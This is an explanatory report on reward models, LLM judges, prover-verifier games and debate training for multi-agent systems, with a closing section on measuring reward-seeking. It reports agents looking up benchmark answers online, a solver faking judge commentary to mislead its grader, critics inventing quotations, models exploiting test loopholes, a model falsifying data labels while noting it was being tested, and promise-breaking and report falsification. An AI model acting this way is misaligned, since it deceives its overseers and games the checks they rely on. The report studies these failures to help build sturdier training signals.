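For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance *d* corresponds to a number of answers *n*. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5.

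| Answers drawn | *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

For reinforcement learning with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.79 when the distance *d* is 4.48, and falls to 1.10 when *d* is twice as large. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same gain.

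Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fitted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training pairs gave better true quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the reward models hardly beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which many developers use as a safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from pairs without a separate reward model.

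On this scale, choosing among sixteen team designs puts mild optimization pressure on OrchRM. Good results in that setting don't show that an orchestrator can train on OrchRM's scores for hundreds of steps.

A measurement from September 2026 relates the safe distance to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

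$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of training pairs and *K* the permitted KL divergence. While *K* is the smaller term, more optimisation helps. Once it passes log *M*, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors. Data is a slow remedy, since going from 10,000 pairs to 100 million doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

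To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts that included programming and mathematics. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains. The experiments selected or reweighted single answers without reinforcement learning, so the formula may not carry over to long agent runs.

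Over-optimisation is harder to prevent because the reward model must extrapolate as the agents change. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* shows that leading defences against reward hacking, which researchers mostly test on data similar to the training data, perform poorly when the data changes. An orchestrator trained only on plan scores would also receive no feedback when a highly rated plan fails. The obvious precaution is to run some of the top-scoring plans periodically and add the failures to the reward model's training data.

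### Retraining the verifier against a deceptive prover

Prover-verifier training makes that precaution systematic by training a model to produce failures on purpose. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. A prover writes solutions, and a verifier scores how convincing they are. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover is told either to write correct solutions (the helpful prover) or to write wrong ones that look right (the sneaky prover).

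The verifier learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the Bradley-Terry loss. The provers then train against the verifier, and their solutions are added to its training data for the next round. The provers and the verifier restart from their original weights each round, so only the training data carries over.

The provers' reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score minus the group average. In the example, a convincing solution has $V'$ = 0.8.

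| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and convincing | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| No more convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier therefore earns −1, less than the convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution with the wrong kind of answer, but it worked worse. The two provers soon developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to tell the styles apart instead of checking the mathematics. The Refiner's edits could similarly reveal the winner in MAS-Loop's pairs.

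With the reward in the table, the sneaky prover needed more training steps each successive round to fool the verifier. Newly trained attackers, which shared no weights with the helpful prover, also took longer. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for as long as it lasted. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because an equally capable prover can predict its mistakes.

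### What people could check, and the cost in accuracy

Prover-verifier training aimed to produce solutions that people can check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, and the main study collected almost 16,000 judgements. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions as accurately as those of the original model.

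They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which suggests that whatever fools a small verifier tends to fool people too. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as a prover trained only for correct answers, reaching about 60% instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for the reader.

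Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small open models. They first trained a solver, rewarding only correct answers, and then froze it. A translator then rewrote each solution in a form the verifier could check, and lost reward if it changed the answer.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
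| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover doing both, as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax nearly disappears. The last row probably exaggerates how much the translator helps. Kim and Lee note that their single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, which was the goal of the original method.

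A translation is a proof of the answer and doesn't have to describe how the solver found it. That is enough for an orchestrator deciding whether to accept a subagent's result. It is much less useful to someone monitoring the subagent for misconduct, because the solver's own reasoning is still as hard to read as before.

Both versions need known answers during training, and both used only grade-school mathematics. When the answers are known, a designer could reward accuracy directly, so the verifier mainly adds legibility. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way will also write checkable solutions to problems without known answers, but they didn't test this.

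### An adversary for team plans

MAS-Loop sets up a related contest within a team, where the Refiner supplies training pairs and also trains against the orchestrator. If the Refiner's revision improves the result, the orchestrator's reward falls by 0.3 times the improvement, because its design had a weakness that the Refiner could fix.

| Original team | Revised team | Orchestrator's reward | Refiner's reward |
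|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.3 | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The Refiner can also leave the design alone, which earns 0.5 if the original answer was right and −0.5 if it was wrong.

Designs from the trained orchestrator scored 63.0% on HotpotQA, or 64.5% after the Refiner's revisions. MAS-Orchestra, an earlier method, reached 54.0% with the same number of team runs in training. Removing the orchestrator's penalty or making it much larger lowered accuracy. A large penalty may do harm because a failure that the Refiner can repair earns less than one it can't, as the table shows, which rewards the orchestrator for failing in ways the Refiner can't repair. With a penalty of 0.3, this incentive is smaller than the full point for a right answer.

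The Refiner's reward comes from running the revised team, so it can't earn reward by being persuasive, as a sneaky prover can. But training then needs two team runs for every design, and OrchRM was built to avoid such runs.

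## Prompted judges: Long-MDR, MAPPA and debate training

When the agents' work changes, developers only have to rewrite a prompted judge's instructions, whereas they would have to collect new labels and retrain a learned reward model. The judge reads the task, the output and usually some guidance on scoring, then writes a verdict or a number. It can score a partly correct list or a single step in the middle of a run. But agents train against the same judge for thousands of attempts, so they can learn to exploit its consistent mistakes.

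### Judging with and without the answer

A judge that receives a reference answer only has to decide whether the output agrees with it, while a judge without one has to work out whether the output is right. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate settings and calls only the first one verification.

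The difference matters most when the agent is better than its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The model could solve only about two thirds of these problems itself. On the rest, it had no reliable answer of its own, so it depended more on how convincing a solution looked. With the reference answers, it would only have had to compare final results.

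A rubric helps a judge less than a reference answer does. It can require a report to cover certain topics and cite its sources, but it usually doesn't identify which claims are true.

### Long-MDR's partial credit and penalties

*Long-MDR* trains a single agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. Its judge receives the reference answer and gives the final answer a score *a* between 0 and 1. Many of the answers are lists or descriptions, so an agent that finds three of four names can earn partial credit. WideSeek-R1 also gives partial credit, but its F1 formula always lowers the score for wrong extra entries, while a judge does so only if it detects them.

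The reward adds a bonus *b* and subtracts penalties *p*:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ a + b - p) & \text{if no round has more than one tool call} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent loses 0.1 for each of four faults: giving up after fewer than three tool calls, reaching a turn's length limit without a tool call or correct answer, repeating stock phrases, and repeating searches. Only the penalty for repeated searches applies to successful attempts. The agent gains a 0.1 bonus for a fully correct answer if the environment never had to tell it to use a tool.

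| Attempt | Judge's score | Bonus and penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| Fully correct, with repeated searches | 1 | +0.1 − 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Half right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half right, with stock phrases and repeated searches | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completely wrong, with the same two faults | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Fully correct, two tool calls in one round | 1 | – | 0 |

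The floor at zero prevents an attempt that breaks the one-call rule from scoring higher than a valid attempt with penalties. It also cancels every penalty on a completely wrong answer, as the fifth and sixth rows show. The penalties for giving up, overrunning and looping therefore matter only when a failed attempt has earned partial credit. When every attempt at a question is completely wrong, the reward doesn't discourage wasted searches, but it also doesn't favour the quickest failure, whereas a subtracted tool-call penalty would.

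The one-call rule wouldn't suit a team, because an orchestrator that starts several subagents in one round, as Kimi's does, would get no reward however good the result. A designer would also have to decide whether one subagent's repeated phrases should lower the reward of the whole team.

*Long-MDR* compares training techniques but never removes a reward term, so its results don't show whether the penalties or the bonus helped. The comparisons cover three other choices:

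- Guidance from a stronger model improved early validation scores. They fell when the guidance continued for ten steps, so the main run used it for only five.
- Allowing 75 tool turns from the start brought little early benefit, and scores later declined. The main run raised the limit from 25 to 50 and then 75.
- Late in training, the agent's behaviour became too uniform and progress stopped. Returning to an earlier version and encouraging more variety led to higher scores than continuing the original run.

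The final 9-billion-parameter agent scored 35.7% on BrowseComp-V³, a set of visual research questions, compared with 32.3% for the next-best agent of similar size.

A judge that compares only the final answer with the reference gives the same score whether the agent works out the answer or copies it. In one training attempt, the agent was asked how many red life rings hung on a hotel railing. After 29 tool calls, it searched for the web address of the input image and found a page about the benchmark that the question came from. It then looked for the question and its answer in code and data repositories. It eventually found the hotel by other means and answered correctly. The developers blocked access to such benchmark and repository pages during the final evaluation.

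### Noise in a judge's scores

*Long-MDR* doesn't divide advantages by the spread of the scores, because doing so would amplify small inconsistencies in the judge's scoring. The next table shows the effect of this division on four equally good answers and on a group with real differences in quality.

| Scores | Mean subtracted, then divided by spread | Only mean subtracted | Average of the other attempts subtracted |
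|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.72, 0.70, 0.72 | ±1 | ±0.01 | ±0.013 |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.20, 0.80 | ±1 | ±0.30 | ±0.40 |

*Long-MDR* uses the method in the last column, which compares each attempt only with the others in its group of *G*:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This makes every advantage slightly larger than subtracting the group mean would. With *Long-MDR*'s groups of sixteen, the increase is about 7%.

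Another way to reduce noise is to ask the judge several times. Kenton and colleagues take eight independent yes-or-no votes on each solution and use the share of yes votes as the reward. For a solution that the judge accepts half the time, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.5 with one vote to 0.18 with eight. Averaging reduces only random disagreement. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong solution 90% of the time, taking more votes brings the reward closer to 0.9.

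Averaging also can't undo the effect of division when all the answers in a group are equally good. It shrinks the differences between their scores, but division then enlarges them to the same size as before.

### MAPPA: a score for every action

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, use a judge to assign credit within a team. Their method, MAPPA, trains three agents that work in a fixed order, each with its own weights. A Gemini model, called a coach, scores every action from 0 to 10.

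For each action, the coach receives the agent's role, input and output, and any result or error message from its tools. It receives the reference answer, or measurements of prediction quality, only when it scores the last agent's final action. It judges earlier actions by how useful they look given the information the agent had at the time.

In one of MAPPA's two experiments, a Data Engineer prepares a dataset, a Modeler trains a prediction model on it, and an Analyst uses the model to make predictions. If the Analyst's code crashed because a file was missing, a shared reward would penalise all three agents. The coach can check the list of saved files, see that the Data Engineer never produced the missing one, and give that agent a low score. The Analyst would still be penalised to some extent, because the rubric gives only 2 or 3 points to an agent whose code crashed due to another agent's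 mistake.

MAPPA can't easily use GRPO, because the later agents receive different inputs in each rollout, even when the task is the same. It instead compares each action with all the actions in the training batch. Before that comparison, each action is credited with its own score and those of the agent's later actions:

$$A_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t} r_\tau$$

The scores $r_\tau$ run from 0 to 1, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Summing them encourages agents to split work into more steps. If a Modeler finishes in one action scored 0.8, that action gets 0.8, but if it takes three actions scored 0.5 each, the first gets 1.5. Limits of two to five turns per agent keep this effect small in the data experiment, but it would be larger in long runs.

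The other experiment used competition mathematics, with one agent to draft a solution, one to run code and one to give the final answer.

| Test | Model size | Before training | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, 32 problems | 1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| AMC, 32 problems | 4B | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| AIME 2025, 30 problems | 1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| AIME 2025, 30 problems | 4B | 49.2% | 66.7% |

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Each comes from one training run, and Li and colleagues chose the best version using the same test problems. Each agent could write only 4,000 tokens, and the 4B agents learned to write less, so part of their gain may come from finishing before the cutoff. The experiments also don't include a team trained on a shared outcome reward, so they don't show how much the coach's credit assignment contributed.

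### When the coach's scores and the results diverge

The data experiment used 64 tasks for training and six for testing. Some tasks required predicting a category (classification) and others a number (regression).

| Measure | Before training | After 11 passes | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful classification attempts | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Successful regression attempts | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
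| Coach's average score for the Data Engineer | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |
| Data Engineer's extra score on regression tasks | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.67 |

Between passes 11 and 21, the team's success rate fell while the Data Engineer's scores rose. The coach scored all three agents higher on regression than on classification throughout, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference.

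The evidence for that explanation is weak. Regression attempts succeeded more often even before training, so some of their higher scores may have been deserved. The later fall in classification success was a difference of only two attempts.

MAPPA's comparison across the whole batch is another possible explanation. If regression actions average 6 points and classification actions average 5, ordinary regression work gets a positive advantage and ordinary classification work gets a negative one. Comparing actions within each task would remove this difference. The difference would also average out across the batch over many rollouts, but MAPPA samples each task only twice at a time, so it could add a lot of noise.

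A coach that rewards sensible-looking work can also lead agents to put on a show for it. In one mathematics example, an agent noticed that it had made a false assumption, but dropped the right approach along with the assumption and got stuck. The coach praised the self-correction and gave 0.8 out of 1. An agent could learn to stage mistakes and corrections, although Li and colleagues don't report this happening. Files and error messages are harder to fake than reasoning, so a coach that relies on them should be harder to fool.

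Li and colleagues propose giving the coach its own scoring history, so that it could detect its own bias toward one kind of task. They also suggest tracing credit backwards from the final result, so that each step would receive credit or blame only for what later steps don't explain. They haven't tested either idea.

### Several rubrics at Moonshot

In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot uses judges on top of verified rewards for coding agents, search agents and others. The judges are generative reward models, which write an evaluation instead of only producing a number. They score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of finished documents. A coding agent can therefore earn reward both for passing tests and for producing something a user would like.

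To limit reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. This should make it harder for a model to learn one trick that works under every rubric. It wouldn't help much if the judge preferred longer answers regardless of the rubric. *Kimi K2.5* gives no comparison with a single rubric, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### How an agent learned to mislead its judge

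Kenton and colleagues followed this process step by step in a single agent. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, using the judge's votes as the reward. The judge never saw the reference answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

The reward kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell. The agent learned to add commentary written as if it came from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained this or similar commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The agent also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems faulty. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it checked the mathematics less carefully.

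Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *FP* count the right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* count the wrong and right ones it rejects. The next table shows why this is more useful than the share of correct verdicts. It uses invented numbers for 75 right and 25 wrong solutions.

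| Stage | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65 | 8 | 0.73 | 82% | 0.53 |
| Late | 73 | 23 | 0.96 | 75% | 0.12 |

The judge in the second row accepts nearly every solution. Its verdict is still correct three quarters of the time, but only because most solutions are right, and its reward barely distinguishes good solutions from bad ones.

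### Rewarding a critic for objecting

Debate training adds a second agent whose job is to expose such mistakes. The two agents have opposed rewards. In the version Kenton and colleagues tested, a solver writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both before voting. If the solver gets a share *r* of the votes, it earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. The same model plays both roles, with different instructions.

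In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. OpenAI explains that two debaters can narrow a large disagreement to simpler and simpler factual claims, until one is simple enough to judge. For example, if one debater identifies the only faulty step in a long proof, the judge may only have to check that step.

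Debate improves the training signal if criticism lowers the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones. In this invented example, criticism reverses the ranking of the wrong and right solutions.

| Solution | Judge's score without a critic | Judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right but plainly written | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The method fails if the critic can damage a right solution as easily as a wrong one. It also loses some of its advantage when the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, because a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself.

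### The experiments up to 2024

Early tests measured whether debate helped a judge choose the right answer. According to a summary of these tests in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped most when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Their quotations then gave the judge evidence it otherwise lacked. The gains were smaller or absent when the judge could read everything.

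In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. In earlier work, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge sided with a lone advocate about 90% of the time, which made the comparison with debate less informative. The 2024 experiment used a better-calibrated judge and still found a significant benefit only for debate.

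### Training with a critic

A more accurate judge is useful for training only if the solver also improves. Kenton and colleagues tested whether it did by comparing the highest accuracy each method reached on problems held out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Check against the reference answer | 77.3% |

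Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the check against the reference answer, a gain of only two points. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with debate, whereas it fell with the judge alone. On tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't make the model worse if training runs too long.

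The two rewards add up to 1, so the team's total reward doesn't indicate whether either agent is improving. Kenton and colleagues instead tested each agent against earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for about the first 40%.

The critic also needed fair comparisons, since a critique of a wrong solution usually earns more than a critique of a right one. In each rollout, training keeps the text up to a randomly chosen turn and generates several versions of the next turn. It then compares critiques of the same solution with each other, which avoids the unequal inputs that led MAPPA to compare actions across a whole batch.

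### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A solver that always loses gets the same score for every solution, so it can't learn. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques longer than a set limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. They think misleading the judge is probably the normal result of debate training without such restrictions. But the limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error in detail.

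The reward affected the critic more than its instructions did. One version of the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, and another to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, both behaved the same way. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems, and they rarely conceded.

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Debate still worked better than the judge alone, and letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge. The reply brought no benefit when the normal judge was used.

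Kenton and colleagues also describe a less encouraging result from another group's concurrent experiment. Debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with false criticisms. The two results are hard to compare because the model in that experiment could solve most of its easier problems before training.

Training the critic and the solver together seems to matter. Debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *CAFE* for single agents that search for answers. Their critic gives advice during the search instead of affecting the reward. Improving only the agent or only the critic stopped helping after a while, but alternating between them kept raising performance.

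Kenton and colleagues tested debate training only with one solver and one critic working on mathematics. In a research team, the solver's side might include an orchestrator and a dozen subagents, who would all share the reward *r* and the resulting credit problem. The critic would also need to see the subagents' sources to check whether the final report represents them accurately.

### When a judge benefits from a critic

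Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether a critic will help. They asked weaker models to judge answers from stronger ones, with and without a critic, but didn't train any models. The score in the table is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer and no critic replied.

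| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The changes for the two smaller programming pairs could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. With only five pairs, this rule is plausible but not established, though developers can test both conditions before training.

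The benefit came mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, its rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting right answers stayed about the same. Replies to the critique made no measurable difference. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

### Panels, position and model families

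A panel of judges might avoid the mistakes of a single judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates about little-known scientific developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and no training took place.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
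| Several people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant. People clearly benefited, but panels of three to seven AI judges brought no significant gain under any voting or discussion method. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, which suggests that panels should mix models.

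Judges can also favour an argument because of where it appears. Earlier work had found that judges could favour whoever spoke second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time. They also repeated every debate with the arguments in swapped order. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic spoke last unless the solver could reply. A constant preference for the last speaker would lower all the solver's scores equally and cancel out, unless it was strong enough to decide every vote.

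A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to assess from these experiments. The agent and judge in *Long-MDR* are both Qwen models, Kenton and colleagues used two Gemini models, and every pair in the table from Elasky and colleagues comes from one developer. None compares a related judge with an unrelated one, so they can't show how far an agent drifts towards its own family's habits. Debate has one advantage here, because a preference for a model's style doesn't favour either side when the same model writes both.

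### Changing the judge's task

Kenton and colleagues also tried two remedies without a critic, and both did worse than the ordinary judge. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one, the agent learned to exploit the judge faster. When numbered steps were required, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

Giving the judge tools looks more promising. Xu and colleagues trained a model called TIR-Judge to run code while it compares answers without seeing a reference. A judge can use code to count the words in a response or repeat a calculation instead of estimating. In training, the judge earns

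$$R = c \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its format and use of tools are both correct} \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *c* is 1 if it prefers the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. It can run code at most three times. On questions about safety and general helpfulness, it gets full credit only if it runs no code, which discourages it from using tools where they are unlikely to help.

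TIR-Judge beat other reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring answers one at a time and by up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. With 8 billion parameters, it reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance at choosing the best answer from a list. These evaluations used fixed sets of answers, but an agent trained against TIR-Judge could still learn to make mistakes that running code doesn't catch, such as writing a program that passes the judge's own tests but fails on other inputs.

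## Whether agents learn the task or learn to please the grader

Some of Avalon-M1's agents learned to use leaked answers, and the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to mislead its judge. If training teaches only tricks like these, developers can remove them one at a time by correcting the score. But training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the task. This would be more serious, because correcting one score would not remove the habit.

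### Exploiting a score and seeking reward

A model exploits a score when it finds a flaw in one particular check, and there is plenty of evidence that this happens. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, for example, models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines the broader concept of reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is any information the model has learned that can guide its behaviour. The grader can be the automated scorer used in training, a test, or a system that monitors the model after release.

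A model can exploit its reward function without trying to please the grader, and vice versa. In one old example, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race, though it had no notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model may never cheat as long as it expects good work to score well, so it can look like a model that learned the task until the grader changes.

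| Situation | Model that learned one trick | Reward-seeker | Model that does what developers intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check has the same flaw as in training | Exploits it | Exploits it | Does the task |
| A new check has a different flaw | Probably misses it | Looks for it | Does the task |
| The model learns that the flaw is gone | May keep trying the trick | Does the task | Does the task |
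| The model learns that grader and developers disagree | Little change | Follows the grader | Follows the developers |

High scores don't show whether a model is seeking reward or doing what its developers intend, because both kinds of model score well when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Good conduct in a safety test is also weak evidence if the model recognises the test. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

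A model's written reasoning is more direct but incomplete evidence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The best evidence would come from changing only what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Teaching a model that grader and developers disagree

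Højmark and colleagues did this with single agents. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and training manuals about what various parties want from code. The documents describe only the preferences, not how AI models respond to them, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. They kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the prompt as a test.

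Most of the preferences are matters of taste. A programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, build a list in one line or with a loop, and catch errors or let the program stop. Neither option is more correct, so somebody's preference is almost the only reason for a model to switch.

An early version of the experiment taught models about one party at a time, and it failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader likes could infer that users like the same things, and change its code for the users' sake.

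The final design therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, while another copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of attempts with double quotation marks, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader wants double}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader wants single}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

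A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preferences where they conflict with the users'. The logit keeps the measure from shrinking when a habit is already very common or very rare, so a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% both count as about one unit.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The original model already favoured the grader, and training it to please users hadn't fully reversed that.

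### The shift over one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues compared four parties in all six possible pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Testing each pair with three coding preferences, and two directions for each preference, required 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint.

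Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. In the three pairings without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. These last three pairings are the most useful control in the study, because if later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents, they should also have responded more strongly to documents about users, leadership and the law.

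The increase was clear on two of the four tests that the researchers examined most closely, and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a certain tool to finish a programming task, but got access only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column applies the same log-odds measure to these rates.

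| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing at all costs didn't make it less honest. The opposite documents nearly ended its promise-breaking, even though they described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The gap was similarly large in another scenario, where the late checkpoint had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed.

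Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated on the tests. On the choice between one-line lists and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its cheating version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the results suggest that a model rewarded for exploiting particular checks can become more responsive to graders in general, although the effect on Kimi K2.5 was small.

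### Other explanations for the shift

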